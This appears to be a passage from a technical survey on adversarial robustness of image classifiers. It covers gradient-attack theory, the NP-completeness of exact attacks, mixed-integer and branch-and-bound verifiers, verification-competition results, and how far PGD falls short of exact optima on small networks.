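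In tests on robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had broken, and on several more. For two of the ImageNet images that AutoAttack missed, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score. These extra successes show that "first-order attack" covers many different searches, and that similar results from one search need not predict what the others will find. They do not contradict the early experiment, which used one loss and datasets with ten classes.

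Mądry and colleagues point out that the universality claim also has a precedent in cryptography. Cryptographers often prove a system secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and one could similarly ask for robustness against attackers limited to gradients. The analogy is useful but loose, because the cryptographic limit covers every efficient algorithm, whereas the conjecture covers a family of methods that an attacker doesn't have to use.

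For adversarial training, a local optimum may be good enough. Training tries to lower the highest loss in the ball. Under conditions given by a theorem of John Danskin, the gradient of that highest loss is the ordinary weight gradient, computed at the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that PGD finds only local maxima, but they argue that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which PGD's result is the highest point. If that result is a true adversarial example, a training step still reduces the loss there and makes some progress towards robustness. This argument doesn't extend to evaluation, because one misclassified point elsewhere in the ball makes the input vulnerable.

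### Convergence guarantees for PGD

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* gives a convergence proof for PGD itself. The network has one hidden layer of m units with softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU, and its weights are random, as they are before training. The attack maximises a squared-error loss within an ℓ2 ball, starting from a random point. The theorem needs three conditions, each up to an unspecified constant:

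- The width m is at least of order d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs.
- The radius ε is below a limit of order 1/(log m)².
- The step size η is below a similar limit and also below ε².

Under these conditions, with high probability, PGD reaches a boundary point within a distance of order √η of some local optimum. The number of steps is at most of order 1/η². To halve the guaranteed distance, an attacker must divide the step size η by four, which multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16. The width condition is also demanding, since d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

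Reaching "some local optimum" does not show how good that optimum is. The paper settles this only for very small balls, where it shows that the boundary has a single local optimum with high probability, so PGD reaches the global one. As the ball shrinks, the gradient points in almost the same direction everywhere in it, so the places on the boundary where it points straight outward move closer together until only one remains. The paper suggests that this effect partly explains the similar losses in the restart experiment.

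All of this applies to the start of training, but evaluators attack networks that have finished training. In the paper's experiments with a deeper convolutional network on MNIST, PGD started from the points that were worst for the attacker. It escaped them easily at first, but escape became much harder after many epochs of adversarial training. The paper concludes that PGD is trustworthy in the initial phase and that the later landscape is probably very complicated.

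In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora obtain a guarantee for PGD during the training of two-layer networks by changing the loss it maximises. They reflect the usual loss about the origin. For the two-class loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the attacker maximises −log(1 + e^m) instead. When the network is confidently right, the gradient of the usual loss vanishes, but the reflected loss has a slope close to −1. Their result for the whole training process holds for any width and initialisation, but it assumes the data are linearly separable.

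Another kind of guarantee avoids the search problem. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that training converges for very wide networks, but it measures the trained network's loss under whatever attack was used in training. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the worst perturbation if that attack fails to find it.

### One gradient step on random networks

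Theoretical work also explains why gradient attacks can work so well. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights whose predicted class is the sign of a single output f(x). They proved that, with high probability, one step along the gradient flips the sign. The step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, so it is small relative to ‖x‖ when d is large. For 784 pixels, 1/√d is about 3.6%.

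The proof has three parts, which show that the output is of moderate size, the gradient is not too small, and the gradient changes little over distances much shorter than ‖x‖. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a simple version of the last step. Suppose the output is at most a in size, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout this region, so following it over a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign must flip. The path cannot get stuck because the gradient is never zero in this region.

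Other papers extend the result to more architectures:

- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, cover random ReLU networks with several layers, provided that the depth is fixed and no layer is exponentially wider than another. The bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with depth.
- *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a broad class of activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel credit it with removing the earlier assumptions about width.
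- Daniely and Mehalel themselves treat convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, with a fixed number of layers and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. One step succeeds with a probability of at least 95%.

Depth limits these results. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost constant, in which case there are probably no nearby adversarial examples to find.

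Daniely and Mehalel describe the distance ‖x‖/√d as "essentially the nearest possible", meaning up to a constant factor. That factor matters for robustness tests. In the one-dimensional example, the attack from the original input finds an error at twice the minimum distance, so it fails at every radius between the minimum and that distance. The theorems leave the constant unspecified, so they do not rule out the same behaviour in a random network. They also concern ℓ2 distance, so they do not directly cover a search confined to an ℓ∞ box.

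### From random weights to trained networks

Random networks are untrained, so it matters whether training preserves their nearly linear behaviour. Bartlett and colleagues left this question open in 2021, and Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem still assumes random weights. Two other papers give partial answers.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay very close to their random starting values during training. In this setting, called the lazy regime, each hidden unit's weights move by at most a constant divided by √m, where m is the number of hidden units. For any given input of length 1 in d dimensions, one gradient step of length of order 1/√d flips the prediction with high probability. This guarantee holds simultaneously for every network in this neighbourhood, whatever training method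 produced it.

The width must lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST, the lower limit is almost nine million hidden units. If the constant is 1, the upper limit exceeds the lower one only when inputs have about three million coordinates or more. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to very high-dimensional inputs, though experiments in the same paper confirm that perturbations of order 1/√d are enough on ordinary trained two-layer networks.

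The theorem also implies that networks in the lazy regime have almost no robustness. With high probability, at least 90% of inputs have an adversarial example within a distance of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights moved further from their starting values. The theory thus guarantees that gradient attacks succeed on networks that are easy to attack anyway. A tester who worries about local optima usually has a network that has resisted a first attack, and that network is probably outside the lazy regime.

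Melamed and colleagues assume that the training inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and they train only the first layer of a two-layer network with a smooth activation. They do not require the weights to stay close to their starting values. They prove that the network is almost linear in directions perpendicular to the subspace, over distances long enough to reach typical adversarial examples. This is plausible because each gradient descent update to a hidden unit's weights is a linear combination of training inputs. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, so the trained network still resembles a random one in those directions.

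Earlier work showed that adversarial examples exist in these perpendicular directions, so the result covers perturbations that can cause misclassification. It does not cover perturbations within the subspace or networks with more layers. It also does not apply to adversarial training, because the perturbed training inputs leave the subspace and can change the perpendicular weights.

Adversarially trained networks are the hardest case for this theory. Bubeck and colleagues note that training against one-step attacks can produce networks that resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step ones, and that training against multi-step attacks makes networks more robust. In 2021, they wrote that understanding this pattern theoretically was still a challenge.

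## Why the optimal attack is hard to find and how exact solvers find it

The theorems that support gradient attacks cover random networks and trained networks that still resemble random ones. For ReLU networks in general, nobody knows an efficient method that is certain to find an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that such a method exists. Exact solvers can still find the optimum on many networks by searching over which ReLU units are on and which are off, rather than following a gradient through the input space.

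### Attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether the ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU networks in the ℓ∞ norm. Their result also holds for the other ℓp norms and for attacks that aim for a specific wrong class. Guy Katz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi show that the special case of adversarial attacks is no easier.

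An NP-complete problem is in NP, meaning that anyone can check a "yes" answer quickly, and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Here, checking an answer means measuring the perturbation and running the network on it. A method that solved this problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would also give a way to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

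To prove the second statement, Marro and Lombardi turn a standard NP-complete logic problem, 3-SAT, into an attack. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause at once. The construction has four steps:

1. Each variable becomes one input coordinate. The original input has every coordinate at 1/2, and ε is 1/2, so the ball contains every point whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1.
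2. A coordinate above 1/2 means "true" and any other value means "false". If t is the coordinate minus 1/2, two ReLU units can compute this as (max(t, 0) − max(t − μ, 0))/μ, which is 0 when t ≤ 0 and 1 when t ≥ μ. The proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital images do, so μ can be the smallest gap between two possible values, and t never falls between 0 and μ.
3. Further units compute the logic. "Not p" is 1 − p. A similar step that switches on when p + q reaches 2 gives "p and q", and one that switches on at 1 gives "p or q".
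4. The network outputs class 1 if the formula is true and the point is not the original input. Otherwise it outputs class 0.

The original input is therefore in class 0, and an adversarial example is any point in class 1. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding corner of the ball is an adversarial example. Conversely, anyone who finds an adversarial example can read a satisfying assignment from its coordinates. Building the network takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time exact attack would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

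PGD would fail on such a network because the output is flat almost everywhere, leaving no gradient to follow. The theorem covers every possible algorithm, not just PGD.

### What the theorem leaves open

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks, which may be nothing like the ones people train. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely they are in practice. They still expect the result to matter, because neural networks can learn relations as complex as Boolean formulas. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show how hard any particular trained network is to attack. The problem is easy for some restricted classes of classifiers. For those that compare a degree-2 polynomial with a threshold, Marro and Lombardi cite a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

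Even networks that encode 3-SAT formulas can be easy to verify when the formulas are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One benchmark has 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, each written as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. One unit per clause is enough to encode the logic, because max(1 − s, 0), where s is the number of true terms in the clause, is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Four of the competing programs solved all 100 problems, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

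Also, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time exact attack only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that exact attacks need exponential time, since many growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential.

Proving that an input is robust is the complementary problem, which Marro and Lombardi note is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is short and easy to check, but no known type of proof is short and easy to check for every robust input.

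### One linear piece at a time

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. An activation pattern lists which units are on, with a positive input, and which are off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that the network is linear on the set of inputs that share a pattern, and that linear inequalities describe this set. Finding the lowest margin on the part of the set inside an ℓ∞ ball is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Solving one for every pattern and keeping the lowest result would give the global optimum. With more than two classes, the solver treats each rival class separately, as in the linear case.

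The one-dimensional example from earlier shows how this avoids local optima. Its margin was

m(δ) = 0.5 − 0.3·max(δ, 0) + 0.2·max(−δ, 0) − 2·max(−δ − 0.5, 0)

with δ between −1 and 1. Three units have eight conceivable patterns, but only three of them occur on a stretch of the interval:

| Range of δ | Units that are on | Lowest margin in the range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | Second and third | −0.30, at δ = −1 |
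| −0.5 to 0 | Second | 0.50, at δ = 0 |
| 0 to 1 | First | 0.20, at δ = 1 |

Solving three linear programs finds the adversarial example at δ = −1, which PGD misses when it starts from δ = 0. But enumeration quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. One of the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues studied has 4,804 ReLU units, and thus about 10¹⁴⁴⁶ possible activation patterns. A practical solver must eliminate almost all of them without checking each one.

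### Encoding one ReLU unit

Tjeng and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a binary variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The encoding also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the unit's input over the whole ball.

Suppose a unit in the first layer receives z = 2p − 3q + 0.5 from two pixels, p and q. In the original image, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, so z = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and q from 0.3 to 0.5. The lowest possible z is l = 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the highest is u = 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8.

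If h is the unit's output, these four inequalities are equivalent to h = max(z, 0):

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0 by the first. The second then requires z ≤ 0, which is the condition for the unit to be off. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds automatically because z is never below l. When a = 1, the fourth gives h ≤ z, so h = z by the second. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third holds automatically because z is never above u.

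In the example, the last two inequalities are h ≤ 0.8a and h ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a). At z = 0.3, a cannot be 0 because h would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.3, so a = 1 and h = 0.3. At z = −0.1, a cannot be 1 because h would have to be at most −0.1 and at least 0, so a = 0 and h = 0. The constraints therefore allow only the correct output.

The complete description of the attack also includes the network's linear layers, the limits on the pixels and the condition that a wrong class scores highest. The solver either finds an adversarial example that satisfies all of these constraints or proves that none exists. It can also minimise the distance to the original input, which gives the minimum adversarial distortion directly.

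### Bounds that settle most units in advance

Only units that could be either on or off within the ball need a binary variable. A unit with u ≤ 0 is always off and outputs zero, while a unit with l ≥ 0 is always on and outputs its input. Tjeng and colleagues call both kinds of unit stable. The unit above is unstable at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.05 its input ranges from 0.05 to 0.55, so it is always on. A smaller ball therefore makes the exact problem easier, and it also makes adversarial examples rarer.

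The example uses interval arithmetic to calculate l and u, taking the worst value of each term separately. This is exact for the first layer, apart from rounding, because the pixels can vary independently. In later layers it gives wider ranges than necessary because it ignores that all the units depend on the same pixels. A linear program gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units whose state is still uncertain.

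Loose bounds can make an exact solver much slower. On one MNIST network, the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair of bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

The number of unstable units predicts the solving time much better than the total number does. These are averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

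| Network | Training | ReLU units | Unstable units | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Against PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers | Against PGD | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the solver took almost 40 times as long on the one trained against PGD as on the certified one. Part of the difference comes from how many rival classes the solver must consider. It can ignore any class that bounds prove can never have the highest score in the ball, which removed an average of 6.6 classes for the certified network and 3.1 for the PGD-trained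 one.

### Branch and bound

For the remaining unstable units, solvers use branch and bound. The solver picks a unit and splits the problem into two regions, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. It then computes a lower bound on the margin in each region. If the bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial example, and the solver discards it along with every activation pattern inside. Otherwise it splits the region again. Once every unit in a region has a known state, the network is linear there and the solver can find the exact minimum margin.

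In the one-dimensional example with ε = 1, the outputs of the three units lie between 0 and 1, 0 and 1, and 0 and 0.5. Taking the worst value of each gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.8, which settles nothing. Now split on the third unit:

- If it is off, δ is at least −0.5, and the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The solver discards this region, which contains the right-hand end where PGD gets stuck.
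- If it is on, δ is at most −0.5, so the first unit must be off and the second must be on. The margin is now linear, with a minimum of −0.3 at δ = −1.

The same split proves robustness at ε = 0.8. The initial bound is −0.34, but after the split the bounds are 0.26 and 0.06. Both are positive, so the ball contains no adversarial example.

The binary search described earlier repeats this calculation at different radii to narrow down the minimum distortion. Starting from the adversarial example at distance 1, the solver finds no error at 0.5 or 0.75, finds one at 0.875, and finds none at 0.8125. These four calls place the minimum between 0.8125 and 0.875, and the true value is about 0.833.

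In the worst case, branch and bound must examine a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, but it often examines far fewer. On the small certified network in the table, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues explored about two regions per image on average, and the median was zero because the initial bounds and simplifications were enough.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why general-purpose mixed-integer solvers are slow on harder networks. Such solvers do not exploit the layered structure of a network, they cannot use the near misses that a gradient attack finds cheaply, and they run mostly on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Specialised verifiers can bound thousands of regions in parallel on a graphics processor. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which encloses each unstable unit between two straight lines:

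αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because h is never below zero or below z. The verifier passes these linear bounds through the network to bound the margin, and adjusts α by gradient ascent to make that bound as high as possible. A local optimum does much less harm here than in an attack, because a poor choice of α gives a looser bound, which may mean more splitting, but the bound is still valid.

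The search order also depends on the goal. Verifiers usually split the region with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. Zhang and colleagues point out that this suits proofs better than attacks, since an attack should reach the fully determined regions quickly. Their attack therefore searches deeper.

### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and undecided inputs

The solver of Tjeng and colleagues is a complete verifier. An incomplete verifier works with an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball and usually some it cannot. If this set contains no error, the input is robust. If it does contain one, that error may not correspond to any real input, so the result is inconclusive. In the example, a verifier that computed only the initial bound of −0.34 at ε = 0.8 would be incomplete. The input is robust, but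 the bound is too loose to prove it.

Incomplete methods are faster but can be much less precise. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best ℓ∞ distance incomplete verifiers could certify was less than half the true minimum distortion. The loss of precision depends heavily on training and data. In the 2026 competition, one entry combined PGD with bounds from the CROWN family but did no branching. It proved 120 properties on a malware-classification benchmark, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. It proved none of 60 deliberately difficult image-robustness problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 27.

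A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided. These count towards the upper bound on robust accuracy but not the lower bound. For the small convolutional network trained against PGD, Tjeng and colleagues found errors for 4.21% of test images and proved that 92.79% were robust, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The remaining 3% were undecided, so the robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%.

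The range was much wider for the network with 500 units, of which an average of 298 were unstable. The solver found errors for 14.36% of the 10,000 images and proved 69.19% robust, leaving 1,645 undecided. An incomplete verifier designed for that network had already proved 372 of those robust, so combining the two sets of proofs leaves 1,273 undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore fail to decide images that an incomplete one proves robust, and combining proofs from several verifiers can settle more images.

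### How large a network exact solvers can handle

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues wrote that sound verification could handle only networks with a few hundred nodes, and their experiments used networks with fewer than 100 hidden units. By 2019, Tjeng and colleagues had run their solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units. At ε = 8/255, the solver reached the time limit on only 0.31% of test images. But that network had been trained with certified training, which keeps most units stable, and it misclassified 73% of unperturbed test images.

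Verifiers have since moved to more accurate networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked α,β-CROWN first among seven tools. It won again in 2026 against twelve others, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues report these results for α,β-CROWN on four groups of image classifiers:

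| Network and data | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units stable. The vision transformers are tiny, and their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 problems unsolved at a radius of only 1/255. Transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLU, so fixing on/off states no longer makes the network linear. The shares of problems solved also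 don't represent typical test images, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks removed images that a quick bound could already prove robust.

Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which would make it far better than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark. There is some reason to doubt this result, because the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The transformer benchmark's designers had also removed images for which a long PGD attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose an unsound verifier. A program that always answered "robust" could get a perfect score if no tool found a counterexample.

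Results on whole test sets are more useful for estimating robust accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks with certified training, using 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 problems (2,994) remained undecided. The undecided share was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, which had 85.4% ordinary accuracy and 60.3% of images proved robust. A narrower version had 83.5% ordinary accuracy, with 66.0% of images proved robust and 6.6% undecided. More images were proved robust for the narrower network, but the results do not show which network is more robust, because the narrower network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% and the wider network's from 60.3% to 74.6%.

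Verifiers are also programs with bugs and rounding errors. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, although this category includes missing counterexamples. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they can check a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Until 2026 they also accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. They now require the input to satisfy the limits exactly.

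Most of these results concern the yes-or-no problem, which can be much easier than finding an optimum. A verifier can stop at the first misclassified point, whereas a solver looking for the nearest one must also prove that none is closer. Marro and Lombardi computed exact ℓ∞ distances for about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver failed to establish the optimum for about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

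## How far gradient attacks fall short of the optimum

On small networks, exact solvers can compute the true optimum, so researchers can check how close gradient attacks come to it. They can measure how much farther the attack's adversarial example is from the original input than the nearest one is, or they can fix the radius and count the vulnerable inputs for which the attack finds no adversarial example. The two methods can give very different impressions. In one large comparison, the shortest distances found by a group of attacks were on average only 2% to 4% longer than the optimum. In another study, PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images on one network.

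### The gap in distance

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues compared distances to adversarial examples for ten MNIST test images. For each image, they looked for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes, which made 90 problems. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and an accuracy of 97%. They repeated the experiment on a second version trained against PGD.

They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which applies gradient descent to minimise the distance to the original image plus a constant times a penalty. The penalty measures how far the target class is from having the highest score. A complete verifier then narrowed down the true minimum by the binary search described earlier. These are the averages over the problems that the verifier solved:

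| Network | Norm | Problems solved | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained against PGD | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained against PGD | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. Carlini and colleagues disregard the third row because it covers only six problems. In the other rows, the average gap is larger than the two average distances suggest. In the second row, for example, the average minimum distance is only 8.5% below the attack's average. The difference arises because the gap column averages the percentages for individual problems, which tended to be higher where the distances were short.

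The verifier timed out on more than half of the ℓ∞ problems for the standard network. Carlini and colleagues also average over all 90 problems, using the shortest distance the verifier had found when it stopped. The average gap is then 6.0% for the standard network and 10.6% for the one trained against PGD. Both figures are probably too low, because a nearer adversarial example may exist wherever the verifier stopped early.

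Many individual results were much worse than average. Carlini and colleagues often found that the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, so the attack's perturbation was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as necessary. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a nine, on the network trained against PGD, the nearest adversarial examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. The 90 problems are therefore more like ten independent observations than 90, and a different choice of ten images could have changed the average noticeably.

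Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to local optima. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled on a worse one. When they first took a small step from the original image towards the nearest example, gradient descent reached it. Random steps did not help much, probably because the space has so many dimensions. With 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/28 with any given direction, so a random step moves the attack only about 4% as far along the useful direction as a deliberate step of the same length, and half the time it moves the wrong way. The deliberate step helps diagnose the problem, but an attacker can't use it because it requires already knowing the nearest example.

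They nevertheless saw the small average gap as support for the hypothesis that first-order attacks are "universal". Comparing the two networks gives some evidence for this. On the 35 ℓ∞ problems that the verifier solved for both, the gap was 12.3% for the standard network and 11.2% for the one trained against PGD. If the training had only made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find, the second network's gap should have been larger.

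These gaps concern an attacker who wants a particular wrong class. An attacker who accepts any error can try all nine classes and keep the closest result. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is a "three", and the attack's best "three" is 10% farther away than that. The closest of the nine results is then at most 10% farther away than the true nearest example, and it may be closer if the attack found a nearer example in another class. The average gap over all nine classes can therefore be a poor estimate of this attacker's gap.

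### UG100 and its pool of attacks

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi measured that untargeted gap on a much larger scale than the 2017 experiment with 90 problems, the only similar evaluation they knew of. They computed the exact distances mentioned in the previous section for nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, using about 20,000 combinations of image and network per dataset. Each group of nine came from three architectures, each trained in three ways: normally, against PGD, and against PGD with pruning and an extra loss term that makes verification easier.

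For each combination, they ran seven methods and kept the nearest adversarial example found. The methods were PGD, a close relative of PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an attack by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, and plain random noise. They then compared that example's distance with the exact ℓ∞ minimum.

The pool's distances were on average 4.09% longer than the minimum for MNIST and 2.21% longer for CIFAR-10. A version of the pool that needed less compute gave similar gaps of 4.65% and 2.04%. Marro and Lombardi also found that the absolute gap was below 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image, in 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases. But this criterion is easy to meet when the distances are short. If the minimum distance is 2/255, an attack can overshoot by almost 50% and still meet it.

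The gaps are smaller than in 2017, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Marro and Lombardi used several attacks instead of one, accepted any wrong class, and tested different networks. Their averages also cover only the cases the solver could settle, which excludes 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases. If the attacks' average gap in the excluded MNIST cases were 20%, the overall MNIST average would be 6.0% instead of 4.09%. Nobody knows whether attacks do worse in these cases, but images that are hard for an exact solver may also be hard for an attack.

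The networks were also much less accurate than those in practical use. The normally trained ones classified 90% to 96% of MNIST images correctly, but only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with pruning classified 32% to 37% correctly.

Marro and Lombardi argue that a predictable gap matters little. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, a tester could divide by 1.1 to get the exact distance. They fitted a straight line relating the pool's distances to the true ones, and it explained more than 99% of the variance on average. An R² of 0.992, the MNIST average, still leaves errors with a standard deviation about 9% as large as that of the distances. This is accurate enough to compare typical robustness between networks, but not to determine whether an image is vulnerable when its nearest adversarial example lies just inside or outside the ε-ball. An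 attack guarantees only that its distance is no shorter than the true minimum, and a corrected distance may be shorter.

Removing FGSM and random noise changed the average R² by much less than 0.001. The PGD relative, the Brendel attack, and the Carlini and Wagner attack together reached an R² of 0.988 on MNIST without the other methods. Marro and Lombardi published all the adversarial examples, both exact and heuristic, as a dataset called UG100, so anyone can compare a new attack with the true optimum without rerunning the solver.

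### The share of vulnerable inputs that PGD misses

A tester who reports robust accuracy at a fixed radius also needs to know how many vulnerable inputs the attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate this. They tested four versions of a small convolutional MNIST network, each trained with a certified method for a different ℓ∞ radius. They ran both PGD and their exact solver on every test image. For these networks, the solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the radius.

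The error rates in their results include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Subtracting these leaves the images that are correctly classified but vulnerable. The missed share is then

missed share = (exact error − PGD error) / (exact error − clean error)

where the clean error is the error rate on unaltered images. The last column below is a calculation from the published error rates:

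| Radius ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the 249 correctly classified images that were vulnerable, or about one in nine, though these were only 0.27% of the 10,000 test images. At ε = 0.4, it overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten points. The missed share rises with the radius, but each row of the table describes a different network, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the radius is the cause.

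The attack also missed a substantial share of the vulnerable images on other networks in the same study. On a network with two hidden layers, trained against PGD, it missed 12% at ε = 0.1. On the network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, it missed at least 28%. For the small convolutional network trained against PGD, the solver left many images undecided, so the missed share could be anywhere from 3% to 50%, depending on how many of those images are vulnerable.

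The adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss can also distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.3, PGD gave a larger convolutional network a robust accuracy of 80.3%, three points higher than the small one. The exact solver put the larger network between 75.8% and 75.9% and the small one at 74.2%. PGD therefore ranked the two networks correctly but almost doubled the larger one's true lead of about 1.6 points.

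### Misses that come from inaccurate gradients

An attack may miss an adversarial example because its gradients are faulty rather than because it reached a local optimum. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) tested how much of the gap came from faulty gradients. They ran PGD from five random starts on three of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues had studied. Whenever this failed, they tried again with two corrections.

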